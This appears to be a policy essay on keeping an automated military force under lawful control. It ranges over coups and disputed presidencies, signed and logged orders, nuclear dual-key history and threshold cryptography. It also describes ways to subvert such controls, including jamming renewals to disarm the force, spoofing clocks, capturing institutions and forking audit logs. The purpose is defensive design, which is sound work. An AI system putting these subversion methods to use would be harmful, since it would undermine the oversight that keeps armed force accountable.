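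Some constitutions divide top command between offices. In Germany the defence minister commands the forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes over only in a formal state of defence, which normally needs a two-thirds vote in parliament. Courts might well strike down an American statute that let the president direct only two of five commands, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of all of them. Congress could more plausibly decide where the machines are based and how much fuel and ammunition they keep. Saudi Arabia has placed similar limits on its human forces. It stationed the regular army near its borders, with National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital, and it restricts the fuel its air force carries on training flights. If only 400 of the 10,000 machines could reach the capital within a day, a president with authority over all of them could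 use no more than 400 there on the first day.

Both the division into five commands and the basing rules hinder operations during a war. A joint commander could take control of all five commands under an authorization that expires after a set period, such as 30 days, unless the legislature renews it. Warning signs include repeated renewals after the fighting has stopped and one officer holding two of the five posts on a supposedly temporary basis.

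Another danger is fighting between automated units, which the history of human coups probably understates. Many coups end without bloodshed because soldiers are reluctant to fire on their own army, and machines ordered to resist one another would have no such reluctance. An order to block another command's forces should therefore start with nonviolent obstruction, such as parking vehicles in their way.

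### When two people claim the office

All of this assumes that everyone agrees who the president is. In three cases they didn't, or weren't sure.

On 21 September 1993 President Yeltsin suspended the Russian parliament, which the constitution gave him no power to do. Parliament named Vice President Alexander Rutskoi acting president, and its speaker told soldiers to disobey Yeltsin. By the next day the Constitutional Court had ruled that Yeltsin had violated the constitution and could be impeached, according to a chronology in The Moscow Times. Rutskoi appointed General Achalov as defence minister, a post that Pavel Grachev, who had broken with the plotters during the 1991 coup attempt, held under Yeltsin. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Retains Military and Cabinet Support* noted that Achalov had been Grachev's immediate superior for much of their careers.

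Grachev publicly backed Yeltsin but tried to keep the army neutral. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) reports that, by several accounts, the ministry's leaders held an emergency meeting on 22 September to decide whom to support. The army stayed neutral until 3 October, when armed supporters of parliament seized the mayor's office and attacked the television centre. Yeltsin came to the ministry at about three the next morning and asked for an assault on the parliament building. Grachev, interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Gaidar's Revolution*, recalled asking for a written order. Yeltsin's chief bodyguard took this as a sign of fear, and Yeltsin angrily promised to put the order in writing. Tanks shelled the building later that morning. The official death toll for the fighting was 147.

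The army sided with Yeltsin even though the court and the parliament both opposed him. Grachev explained this partly by saying that he had put friends in the senior posts and was sure none of them would betray him. The violence by parliament's supporters probably mattered as much.

After Côte d'Ivoire's presidential run-off of 28 November 2010, each candidate had the backing of a state institution. On 2 December the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner with 54% of the vote. The next day the Constitutional Council, led by an ally of President Laurent Gbagbo, threw out the votes of seven northern departments and declared Gbagbo the winner with 51%. The electoral code allowed the Council to annul the election and call a new one, but not to pick a different winner. The UN's envoy, whose role in the country's peace process included certifying the result, certified Ouattara's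 victory. Both men took the presidential oath on 4 December.

The army's chief of staff sided with Gbagbo, and the former rebels who held the north sided with Ouattara. The regional central bank recognised Ouattara, which made it hard for Gbagbo to pay his soldiers. By the end of March the chief of staff had taken refuge at the South African ambassador's residence and the head of the gendarmerie had defected. Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo on 11 April, after French and UN helicopters attacked his heavy weapons. About 3,000 people had died. In May the same Constitutional Council proclaimed Ouattara president. The bank's decision would have put less pressure on an automated force, which doesn't need salaries to keep fighting.

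Confusion over who is in charge can arise even when nobody is trying to seize power, as it did in Washington on 30 March 1981, after a gunman shot President Reagan at 2.27 p.m. Reagan was soon under anaesthetic, and Vice President Bush was on a plane over Texas. White House officials drew up the papers that would have made Bush acting president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, but an aide locked them in a safe. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control until Bush returned and that the government was not considering any alert measures. He was wrong about the succession, in which the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate come before the secretary of state. He was also wrong about the alert, because Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had just raised the readiness of some bomber crews. The two men argued about it in the Situation Room.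 Military orders ran through Weinberger, not Haig, and no order came that forced anyone to choose between them. Bush reached the White House at about 7 p.m.

For several hours, machines that obeyed the president would have had nobody to obey. A written line of succession wouldn't have solved the problem, because it takes effect only when someone declares that the president can't serve, and nobody did. The Twenty-fifth Amendment does cover the harder case in which the president says he is fit but the vice president and most of the cabinet say he isn't. The vice president is then in charge while Congress takes up to 21 days to decide. The law is rarely this clear about who is in charge during other disputes over who holds office.

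### Four rules for rival claimants

The simplest rule is for the machines to obey whoever held the office before the dispute began. They can follow it without any new information. But the rule rewards an incumbent for refusing to concede, because he keeps command for as long as the dispute lasts. It would have favoured both Yeltsin and Gbagbo. A foreign enemy that preferred the incumbent could help him by hacking the vote count enough to keep the result in doubt.

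Some states instead hand power to a neutral caretaker, but the parties then fight over who the caretaker will be. From 1996, Bangladesh put a former chief justice in charge during elections. In 2004 the government raised the judges' retirement age, and the opposition accused it of doing so to choose the next caretaker. The dispute ended in January 2007 when an army-backed government took over, and the election was held almost two years late.

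Machines could instead follow a court's ruling. Courts hear both sides and give reasons, and a ruling is a definite document that the court could sign and send to the machines. But a president could subvert this rule by appointing loyal judges, years ahead if necessary. In Ivory Coast, machines following the rule would have fought for Gbagbo all winter and changed sides in May. A ruling may also leave it unclear who commands the army. In Russia, the judges found that Yeltsin could be impeached, but they did not tell the army to obey Rutskoi. Rulings also take time, and an enemy could exploit the delay. The US Supreme Court settled the 2000 election 35 days after the vote, and an attack on the judges could make the delay longer.

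A legislature's certificate, signed by its presiding officers, has a stronger democratic claim and can come faster. But the majority can capture it, and so can anyone who controls entry to the chamber, since keeping out a few dozen members may change the majority or prevent a quorum. An enemy can keep members out with a bomb threat. The rule also works poorly when the legislature is a party to the dispute, as it was in Moscow, or when its term has expired, as in Côte d'Ivoire, which had not elected a parliament since 2000.

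The last possibility is a freeze, in which the machines go on defending the country against attack but launch no attacks abroad and carry out no operations at home until the dispute ends. Because neither claimant gets the army, the police, the bodyguards and any private militia matter much more, and a claimant who has those wins without using the machines. The coup Davidson describes, with 10% of the force, depends on the rest staying inactive in this way. A claimant can also stretch the meaning of "defence" to cover action against protesters by describing them as foreign agents. An enemy's best move is to sponsor a claimant, wait for the freeze, and take something that only an offensive could win back.

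For a freeze to be tolerable, it should start only when institutions that the law names in advance reach contradictory findings about who is president. If a claim to the presidency were enough, anyone could disarm the country by making one. The machines must also return to base, because a freeze that left them around the parliament would favour whoever had sent them there.

### One disputed election, hour by hour

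In an invented republic, President A's term ends at noon, and the electoral commission has declared challenger B the winner. A appointed most of the constitutional court and controls the police. The table covers only the case where the machines have no other safeguard, such as a check on whether each order is lawful.

| Time and event | Last undisputed authority | Court's ruling | Legislature's certificate | Freeze |
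|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00: the court voids three provinces and declares A re-elected | A commands | A commands, now for a new term | A commands until noon | A commands |
| 10:00: the legislature certifies B by four votes | A commands | A commands | B will command from noon | The findings conflict, so the freeze begins and machines return to base |
| 12:00: both take the oath | A commands | A commands | B takes command | Neither can order attacks or domestic operations |
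| 13:00: A orders the legislature cleared; B orders A's arrest | Machines clear the legislature | Machines clear the legislature | Machines arrest A | Machines reject both orders |
| 15:00: a neighbour's drones and troops land on a disputed island | A can defend and counterattack | A can defend and counterattack | B can defend and counterattack | Machines shoot at the landing force but can't strike its bases |
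| 18:00: A's police march on the legislature | The building is already empty | The building is already empty | Machines can block the police | Police clear the building while the machines stay at base |

Each of the first three rules produces a winner within hours, and any politician can work out months ahead which institution to capture. The freeze avoids that, but A still wins by evening using ordinary police. Two exceptions would improve the freeze. The machines could retake any of the country's territory that an enemy had seized since the freeze began, and they could keep the entrances of the court and the legislature open without arresting anyone. The second exception is itself a domestic use of the automated force, and A would certainly call it a coup.

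Another improvement is to let any two of the commission, the court and the legislature settle the matter. In the invented republic, that gives B an answer at 10:00, two hours before A's term ends, so the freeze never starts. A would have to capture two institutions instead of one. In Côte d'Ivoire, the commission and the Council disagreed and there was no working legislature to break the tie, so the machines would have stayed frozen until somebody gave way. If the UN envoy had held the third vote, Ouattara would have had command on 3 December 2010, the day before the two inaugurations. Côte d'Ivoire had agreed to outside certification as part of a peace deal after a civil war, but few other governments would let a foreign official help decide who commands their army.

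## Proving that an order is genuine and keeping a record that cannot be quietly changed

A list of who may order what is useless if a machine can't distinguish a real order from a forgery. Suppose a regional commander wants 40 machines to patrol a strip of border for two days. He could give a human battalion this order in one sentence, because the soldiers know who he is and roughly what a patrol involves. An order to machines has to spell out everything they will check.

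| Part of the order | Example | What each machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Commander, Northern Region | The signature fits the public key listed for that office |
| Legal basis | Border Authorization 14 | The authorization is in force and covers patrols |
| Recipients | 40 numbered machines | Its own number is among them |
| Area | A strip 12 km long | The strip lies inside the commander's region |
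| Time limit | 06:00 on 3 May to 06:00 on 5 May | The current time falls between the two |
| Permitted force | Return fire only | The office may authorize that much force |
| Serial number | 2,117 | It is higher than the last number accepted from that office |

The commander reads the order on a screen, puts a card holding his private key into a reader and enters a PIN. The card then signs the hash of the whole order. He has to trust the screen, because software that displayed one order and sent another to the card would still get a valid signature. Each machine checks the signature and then each remaining line of the order, which takes a fraction of a second, and rejects the order if anything fails. Whoever is authorized to change the list of offices and public keys must also sign it, or an intruder could add his own key.

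The check on the legal basis is the weakest. A machine can confirm that Authorization 14 exists and hasn't lapsed, but not that parliament had the power to pass it or that "patrol" is an honest description of the operation. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, find the same gap in the protocols companies use for AI agents, which can establish that an agent had technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. They propose registering every AI system to a legally responsible person and having software evaluate machine-readable legal terms each time the system acts. That would make it easier to find who is answerable, but a government could still write the terms to suit itself.

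### Replayed, revoked and expired orders

An enemy who can't forge an order can still record a genuine one and transmit it again a month later. Each machine guards against this by storing the highest serial number it has accepted from each office and rejecting any order whose number isn't higher. The time limit also helps, because a machine rejects an order that has expired.

Cancelling an order requires another signed message that gives the number of the order it revokes. The revocation needs as much authentication as the original, or an enemy could cancel orders at will, but this requirement can delay the cancellation of an order sent by mistake. On 20 February 1971, an operator at the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, loaded the wrong tape and sent American broadcasters a national emergency message with the correct code word. The first attempts to cancel it lacked the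 right code word, and the staff took about 40 minutes to send a proper cancellation.

A machine that has lost radio contact won't receive a revocation. Expiring authorizations limit the damage. If permission to operate lapses after six hours unless the commander renews it, a machine that is cut off can follow a cancelled order for six hours at most. But the enemy can then disarm the force by jamming its radios for six hours, which blocks every renewal. Ordinary interference is much less likely to do this. If the commander renews every hour and 30% of messages are lost at random, the chance of losing six in a row is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%.

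An order's time limit should depend on what the order permits. Permission to attack should probably last an hour or so, since the harm from an attack that continues after it is cancelled may be irreversible. Permission to shoot down incoming missiles could last for weeks. Both limits depend on the machine's clock, and an enemy who fakes the satellite signals that set it could make the machine treat an expired order as valid. Each machine therefore needs an internal clock that rejects sudden backward jumps.

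### How nuclear orders are authenticated

Public knowledge of how American nuclear orders work comes largely from former officers such as Bruce Blair, who served in a missile launch crew, and current details may differ. The president carries a card of codes, nicknamed the biscuit. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers with the matching characters from the card. The centre then sends the forces a coded message of roughly 150 characters, containing the chosen war plan, the launch time and authentication codes. Crews in missile silos and submarines open a safe and compare the codes in the message with sealed ones.

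In this last step, sender and receiver hold the same secret, so anyone who opened the safe could use it to help forge an order. That risk is tolerable underground or in a submarine, but an automated army would lose machines to the enemy every week. If each machine held a shared code, one captured drone could help the enemy command the others. With digital signatures, a captured drone contains only public keys, which the enemy can't use to sign orders.

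Signatures don't fix the nuclear system's other weakness, which is that the codes identify a card, not the person holding it. While doctors treated President Reagan after he was shot in 1981, FBI agents took his card as evidence along with his clothes. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, later wrote that an aide had lost the codes and hidden the loss for months.

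An authentication card or a digital signature can confirm who gave an order, but not whether that person was in a fit state to give it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and eventually discharged him.

### Orders signed before the event

Some orders have to be given in advance, because a missile may arrive before a commander can read a screen. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for these cases. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments they want in case they later can't decide. Commanders would decide what a system may do while they still had time to think and consult experts.

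Before signing, they would have to work with the system in trials and simulations that run at a speed people can follow. Devitt would slow down simulations of a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, and speed up simulations of an undersea vehicle that may cruise uneventfully for long stretches. For a swarm, the designers would break its joint decisions into parts that a commander can understand. The aim is for the signer to meet the ordinary conditions of responsibility, which include knowing enough about the system to foresee what it will do.

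The chapter offers a method and leaves the legal and operational limits to whoever drafts each directive. Its medical analogy is weaker than it looks, because patients bear the consequences of their own directives, while a commander's directive may kill strangers. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that the patient never imagined this situation, but an autonomous weapon may have nobody present to notice the same about its commander.

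Britain already relies on something similar. Each new prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of its four nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A directive for machines should also lapse when the signer leaves, and sooner if someone changes the software that the signer tested.

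### A record that shows tampering

After the border patrol, somebody may wish that order 2,117 had said something else. The simplest protection for a command record is to link its entries, so that each one includes the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of the nth entry. Changing entry 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every hash after it, but a ministry that runs the log can recompute the whole chain in seconds and present the new version as the original. It can't do so undetected if a court, the legislature and the audit office each receive the latest hash every hour. They can't learn anything about the orders from the hash, but it won't match the log if the ministry later rewrites any entry it covers.

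With a simple chain, checking one old order means recomputing every later entry. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, makes this check much quicker. Software hashes each order, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remains, called the root, which the court keeps.

Suppose the log has eight orders and the ministry wants to prove that order 5 is among them. It gives order 5 to the court, along with three hashes: that of order 6, the joint hash of orders 7 and 8, and the joint hash of orders 1 to 4. The court's software hashes order 5, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final result matches the root. Three hashes are enough because 8 = 2³. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so proving that one order is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640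 bytes. Doubling the log to two million adds one more hash.

The other orders stay secret if a long random number is added to each one before hashing. Military orders are formulaic, so without that number, someone who saw the hash of order 6 could try likely wordings until one matched.

Web browsers have depended on a system like this for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate that a specialised company signs. In 2011 an intruder at one such company, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, issued hundreds of false certificates with valid signatures, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Google engineers responded with certificate transparency, a set of public logs built as Merkle trees. Since 2018 the Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that come without signed promises from these logs to include them. The logs didn't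 stop the security company Symantec from issuing certificates for Google's domain without permission in 2015, but Google found them in the logs within days.

An automated force could copy the browser's rule and reject any order that lacked proof of inclusion from, say, two of three independent log keepers. Nobody could then give the machines an unlogged order without also tampering with their software. But two log keepers could block any order by withholding their proofs, so the standing orders for missile defence would have to be in the log well before an attack.

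Certificate logs work because anyone can read them, so Google, for example, can spot a certificate it didn't request. Only a few judges, legislators and auditors with security clearances would be able to read a military log, so a villager couldn't search it for orders about her village. The ministry might also show each reader a different version of the log. Readers can catch this by comparing the root hashes of their versions, which reveals no secrets. They should also expect false alarms. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, left one certificate log permanently inconsistent.

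### What a valid signature leaves open

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should already have retired it. A government review board reported in 2024 that the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained it. The State Department discovered the intrusion from unusual entries in its access logs.

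The same method would help an automated force. If every office gets a notice whenever an order enters the log under its name, a commander who sees an order he never gave can have his key revoked. The log also limits the damage a stolen key can do. Orders logged before the theft remain trustworthy, and the thief can't backdate a new one because the court already holds the earlier roots.

Theft of a signing card can be detected, but a commander forced to sign at gunpoint produces the same signature as one who signs freely. Some burglar alarms accept a second PIN that appears to switch them off but calls the police. A signing card could have a similar PIN, though it would work only if the captor didn't know about it.

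A more common problem is the officer who signs freely but hardly knows what he is approving. Witnesses raised it in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn telling the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. "Authenticate" in the headline refers to this human judgement, not to checking signatures, which software can do as fast as anyone can send orders.

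A good command record would include how long each recommendation was on the officer's screen. An officer who approved 400 strikes in an hour had an average of nine seconds for each. A court would want to know that, although it wouldn't prove carelessness, since colleagues may have studied the targets for weeks. The record should also include the software's reasoning. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that this is necessary but not sufficient, because knowing which data an algorithm weighed most heavily doesn't explain why the strike was justified.

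### What a good record would have settled about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026); Iranian state media gave a toll of 182. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, with the help of Maven, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets.

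Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from anonymous officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from about 2016 that show a fence between the school and the compound, and a separate entrance for the school. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The targeting software warned that information on possible targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

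A tamper-evident record could have settled several points on the day of the strike:

- who approved the target, and when
- which database entry they relied on, and when anyone had last verified it
- whether the warning appeared for this target, and who dismissed it
- whether software or a person first proposed the site, which The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining

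The log would not have corrected the database. The entry that listed the school as a military site would still have been wrong, even with a valid signature and an unbroken chain of hashes. The log also would not have shown why the analysts' observations never reached the database, because it would have contained only the entries that were made. A court would have to decide whether the rush excused the commanders.

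Keeping a record also doesn't ensure that anyone publishes it. Cohen reports that the military established within a week that the United States was responsible for the strike, and that an investigator from outside Central Command, which ran the war, submitted findings to the command in April. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed. As of early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One official said the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). O'Connor writes that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November, and no report of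 their release had appeared by 5 December.

Critics of the Pentagon fear that political pressure will change the findings before anyone outside sees them. If Congress had received the root of the targeting log on 28 February, it could at least check whether the log entries behind the eventual report matched those that existed that day.

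## Learning from nuclear weapons that two governments had to release

Requiring a second person's approval can stop one person from giving an order alone, while a good record can only show who approved it. The longest trial of such a rule involved American nuclear weapons in Europe that, from 1958, were under a dual-key arrangement, in which two separate authorities must each act before a weapon can be used. Neither the United States nor its ally was supposed to be able to fire these weapons alone.

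### From Thor to today's shared bombs

Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at 20 stations in eastern England. Each carried a 1.44-megaton warhead, nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, RAF crews ran the missiles because the British government didn't want American servicemen running the sites, while American officers controlled the warheads because American law required it. An agreement of February 1958 required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch.

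Storing the warheads at one base in Suffolk would have been the simplest way to keep them under American control, but getting the missiles ready would then have taken up to 57 hours. The two air forces instead fitted the warheads in advance, which cut the time to 15 minutes, and used two keys. The British key started the missile and the American key armed the warhead. The keys went into a switch with two positions, "War" and "Peace", and Time described a widely printed photograph of an American major with them around his neck.

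During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and British officers at the same sites were on different levels of alert. A two-key system guarantees that either government can block a weapon's release, but it does not guarantee that they will agree on how serious an emergency is.

Thirty Jupiter missiles in Italy and fifteen in Turkey also required release by two governments, but President Kennedy didn't rely on that requirement. On 22 October 1962, the day he told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the Americans guarding the Jupiters to destroy or disable them if anyone tried to fire them without the president's authorization. The United States removed the missiles from both countries the following year.

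NATO still shares nuclear weapons, but it divides the work differently. The United States keeps about 100 bombs in vaults under aircraft shelters at European air bases, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have aircraft that can deliver them, though Turkey has only a reserve role (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*). NATO describes American control and custody of the bombs as "absolute". A host government can refuse to let its pilots fly, but it can't release a bomb. In June 2026, the United States was open to extending the arrangement, and Poland and the Baltic states were prominent in the talks (The Aviationist, *Discussions ongoing to expand US nuclear presence Europe* (2026)).

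A failed coup in Turkey, one of the host countries, strained this arrangement in July 2016. The authorities then arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where the United States kept an estimated 50 bombs, and cut the base's mains power for about a week, but the bombs stayed in their vaults.

### How the bombs got locks

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for the US Congress, toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries. US law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons. The chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a closed session of the committee that they had found "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962).

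The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* preserves the details from a February 1961 briefing for former secretary of state Dean Acheson. At one allied base, fighter-bombers armed with nuclear weapons stood ready to take off within five minutes. One American serviceman stood inside the fence with two of these aircraft, and one American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. The pilots could simply have taken off with the bombs. Elsewhere, a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall.

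Requiring two keys adds protection only while different parties control them. If a plotter has a 1% chance of getting each key, independently of the other, he has a 0.01% chance of getting both. If the American key hangs on the wall of a room that the host's crew controls, the chance of getting both goes back up to 1%.

Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock that Americans would control, in case someone seized the weapons or there was what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The worry wasn't far-fetched, since the Turkish army had overthrown its government that May. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on what a lock might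 achieve. From easiest to hardest, it could:

- stop a deranged individual
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a war
- keep a weapon useless after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it

Wiesner thought the equipment of 1962 would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Nothing available could fully achieve the last aim, which required a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

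The device became known as a permissive action link. Its workings are secret, but *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives an outline based on unclassified documents. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering the right code, which in recent models has six or twelve digits. After too many wrong codes, the weapon permanently disables itself. This limit provides most of the protection, because without it a thief who could try one six-digit code per second would get through all million of them in less than twelve days. If the weapon allowed only five attempts, his chance of finding the code would be 5 in a million.

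Bellovin also inferred that the lock blocks a step required for every detonation, and that taking the lock apart doesn't reveal the code. He advised designers of computer security to find the one path that every use must take and block that path.

Senior officers resisted the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee in September 1962 that American troops might be left with useless weapons if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The committee partly agreed, and wanted locks where allied troops could reach the weapons but not on American ships. Wiesner's memorandum offered the option of giving the code to the American officer with the weapons if circumstances demanded it. Doing so would make the weapons as ready to use as they were before the locks, but would also bring back the risk of unauthorized use.

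According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front, since the Soviets couldn't use any they captured. Wiesner's installation schedule ended in August 1964, but some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks ten years later.

### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order didn't cover the Minuteman missiles in American silos. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on them until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles eventually got a code, but Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, said that the code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it.

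Blair (2015) cites the technical manual of June 1973, under which the eight code switches were normally set to zero. The launch checklist had the crew turn a switch to unlock the missiles, with no step for entering a different code first. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force had told Congress that no Minuteman crew had ever used eight zeros to unlock a missile.

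Blair's documents are more convincing than the denial. The word "normal" in the manual allows for a different wartime code, but the checklist had no step for entering one. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, also wrote in its history of 1977 that it needed to remove the code from the launch centres to end their ability to launch independently. The crews therefore had the code until then, whatever its digits were. After its removal, it reached them only as part of a launch order.

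The command made the change because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift, and it needed another safeguard to replace that person's oversight. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules. An inspector of an automated force should therefore check whether the locks exist, who has the codes, and whether the second approver is awake.

### Three safeguards that share a name

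"Dual key" can refer to a veto between states, a rule that two people in one service must act together, or a code that a higher headquarters holds, and each of these protects against different people.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Whom it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto between states | An officer of each government | A government acting alone | One side seizes the other's key |
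| Two-person rule | Two members of one service | A single rogue or unstable person | The two collude, or one is asleep |
| Code held higher up | The headquarters and the crew | A crew or a thief acting without orders | The headquarters gives a bad order, or the crew already has the code |

The two-person rule applies to more than launching. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two vetted people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. In the control centres of the older Titan missile, two officers had to turn keys ten feet apart. The computer scientist Matt Blaze concluded that the security inside such a site was suited to stopping a lone wrongdoer among trusted colleagues, not a sustained attack. The Soviet Union relied even more on people. It declined an offer of American lock technology in 1971 and had the military,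 the KGB and a political officer watch one another.

A Minuteman crew member today needs both a colleague and a code to launch. One officer told Air Force Global Strike Command that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That may be true of the missile, but the president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the advisers he consults must then pass on the order and carry it out, as the Congressional Research Service explains. No cabinet member can block the order (Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*), and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's attempt to make himself a check on the president in 1974 had no basis in the written procedures.

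Every lock below the president checks whether an order came from the president, so a genuine but disastrous order opens all of them. The locks strengthen the president's control by preventing anyone else from acting without the president. In the nuclear forces, people still have to turn the keys and could refuse. An automated force that copied the codes but had no crews would obey the president completely, which is what Forethought calls singular loyalty. Of the three safeguards, only the veto between states limits a head of government, as it did when Kennedy could not launch a Thor missile without the British.

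### Bombs in a vault and drones in the field

Joint control is harder with an automated force than with the shared bombs. The bombs are few and guarded, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a government can tolerate a slow lock. Minuteman crews change their codes once a year by visiting each launch site, and a visit can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Visits of that length to 10,000 machines would take 200,000 hours, and the machines' software might need an update every week. The owner would have to send new keys and software by radio, and whoever controlled that channel could replace the lock.

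Requiring two governments to approve every order causes a different problem when orders are constant. Suppose the machines need 2,000 orders a day and each government independently answers 95% of requests in time. Both answer in time for 0.95² of the orders, or about 90%, so roughly 195 orders a day fail even though neither government objects to them. Commanders would soon ask for blanket approvals. The same pressure for speed is why the Thor missiles carried their warheads in peacetime and why one serviceman was left guarding two armed aircraft.

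Physical possession also matters more with drones than with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil but not the codes to use it, and in 1994 it agreed to give the weapons up. The lock on a nuclear bomb protects much of what is hard to make. A drone's airframe, motor and explosive will work with a new control board, and soldiers in the war in Ukraine have reused captured drones by fitting new electronics. A code might keep a stolen drone out of action for days, but probably not for years.

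Some nuclear practices would still work. The code should be kept away from the weapon, and repeated wrong entries should lock the machine, though for a drone the lock should be reversible, or an enemy could disable thousands by sending them bad codes. Each government can also keep a physical part that the other needs and that new software can't replace. One ally might own the launch vehicles, for instance, while the other guards the ammunition in its own vaults.

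Joint control is most plausible for a force like the Thors, such as a few hundred long-range strike drones that a large ally bases in a smaller country. The two governments would use them rarely and would usually have hours to decide. They could approve each mission, with its area and time limit, instead of every shot. A shared force for patrolling a border might also work if each government approved a month of patrols at a time and either could withdraw its consent. Joint control suits air defence badly because a broken link to the ally's capital would stop the defences from firing while missiles were in the air. No major power is likely to let a foreign government veto the use of the main force defending its own territory.

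A foreign key could obstruct a self-coup in a smaller state, because a president who wanted shared machines to surround the legislature would need the ally's consent. But the ally might prefer him to the opposition, or might withhold its key in a real war to extract a concession. Pakistani officials similarly feared that American locks for their nuclear weapons would contain a hidden switch that Washington could use to turn the weapons off. Both Thor keys also belonged to executives, so a president and a prime minister who agreed could have fired the missiles without asking Congress or Parliament.

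## Requiring several people to approve an order with threshold cryptography

The Thor missiles needed both keys, so losing either one would have disabled them. Threshold authorization can tolerate lost keys because any k of the n key holders can make an order valid, for example any three of five. Mechanical locks can enforce such a rule, but only clumsily. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. The paper shows how to enforce the same kind of rule with school algebra instead of locks.

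### Splitting a key into shares

Only one straight line passes through any two given points. Suppose the secret key is 7. Software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Each holder gets one point on the line as a share:

- Holder 1: f(1) = 10
- Holder 2: f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
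- Holder 3: f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

If holders 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of holders get the same key.

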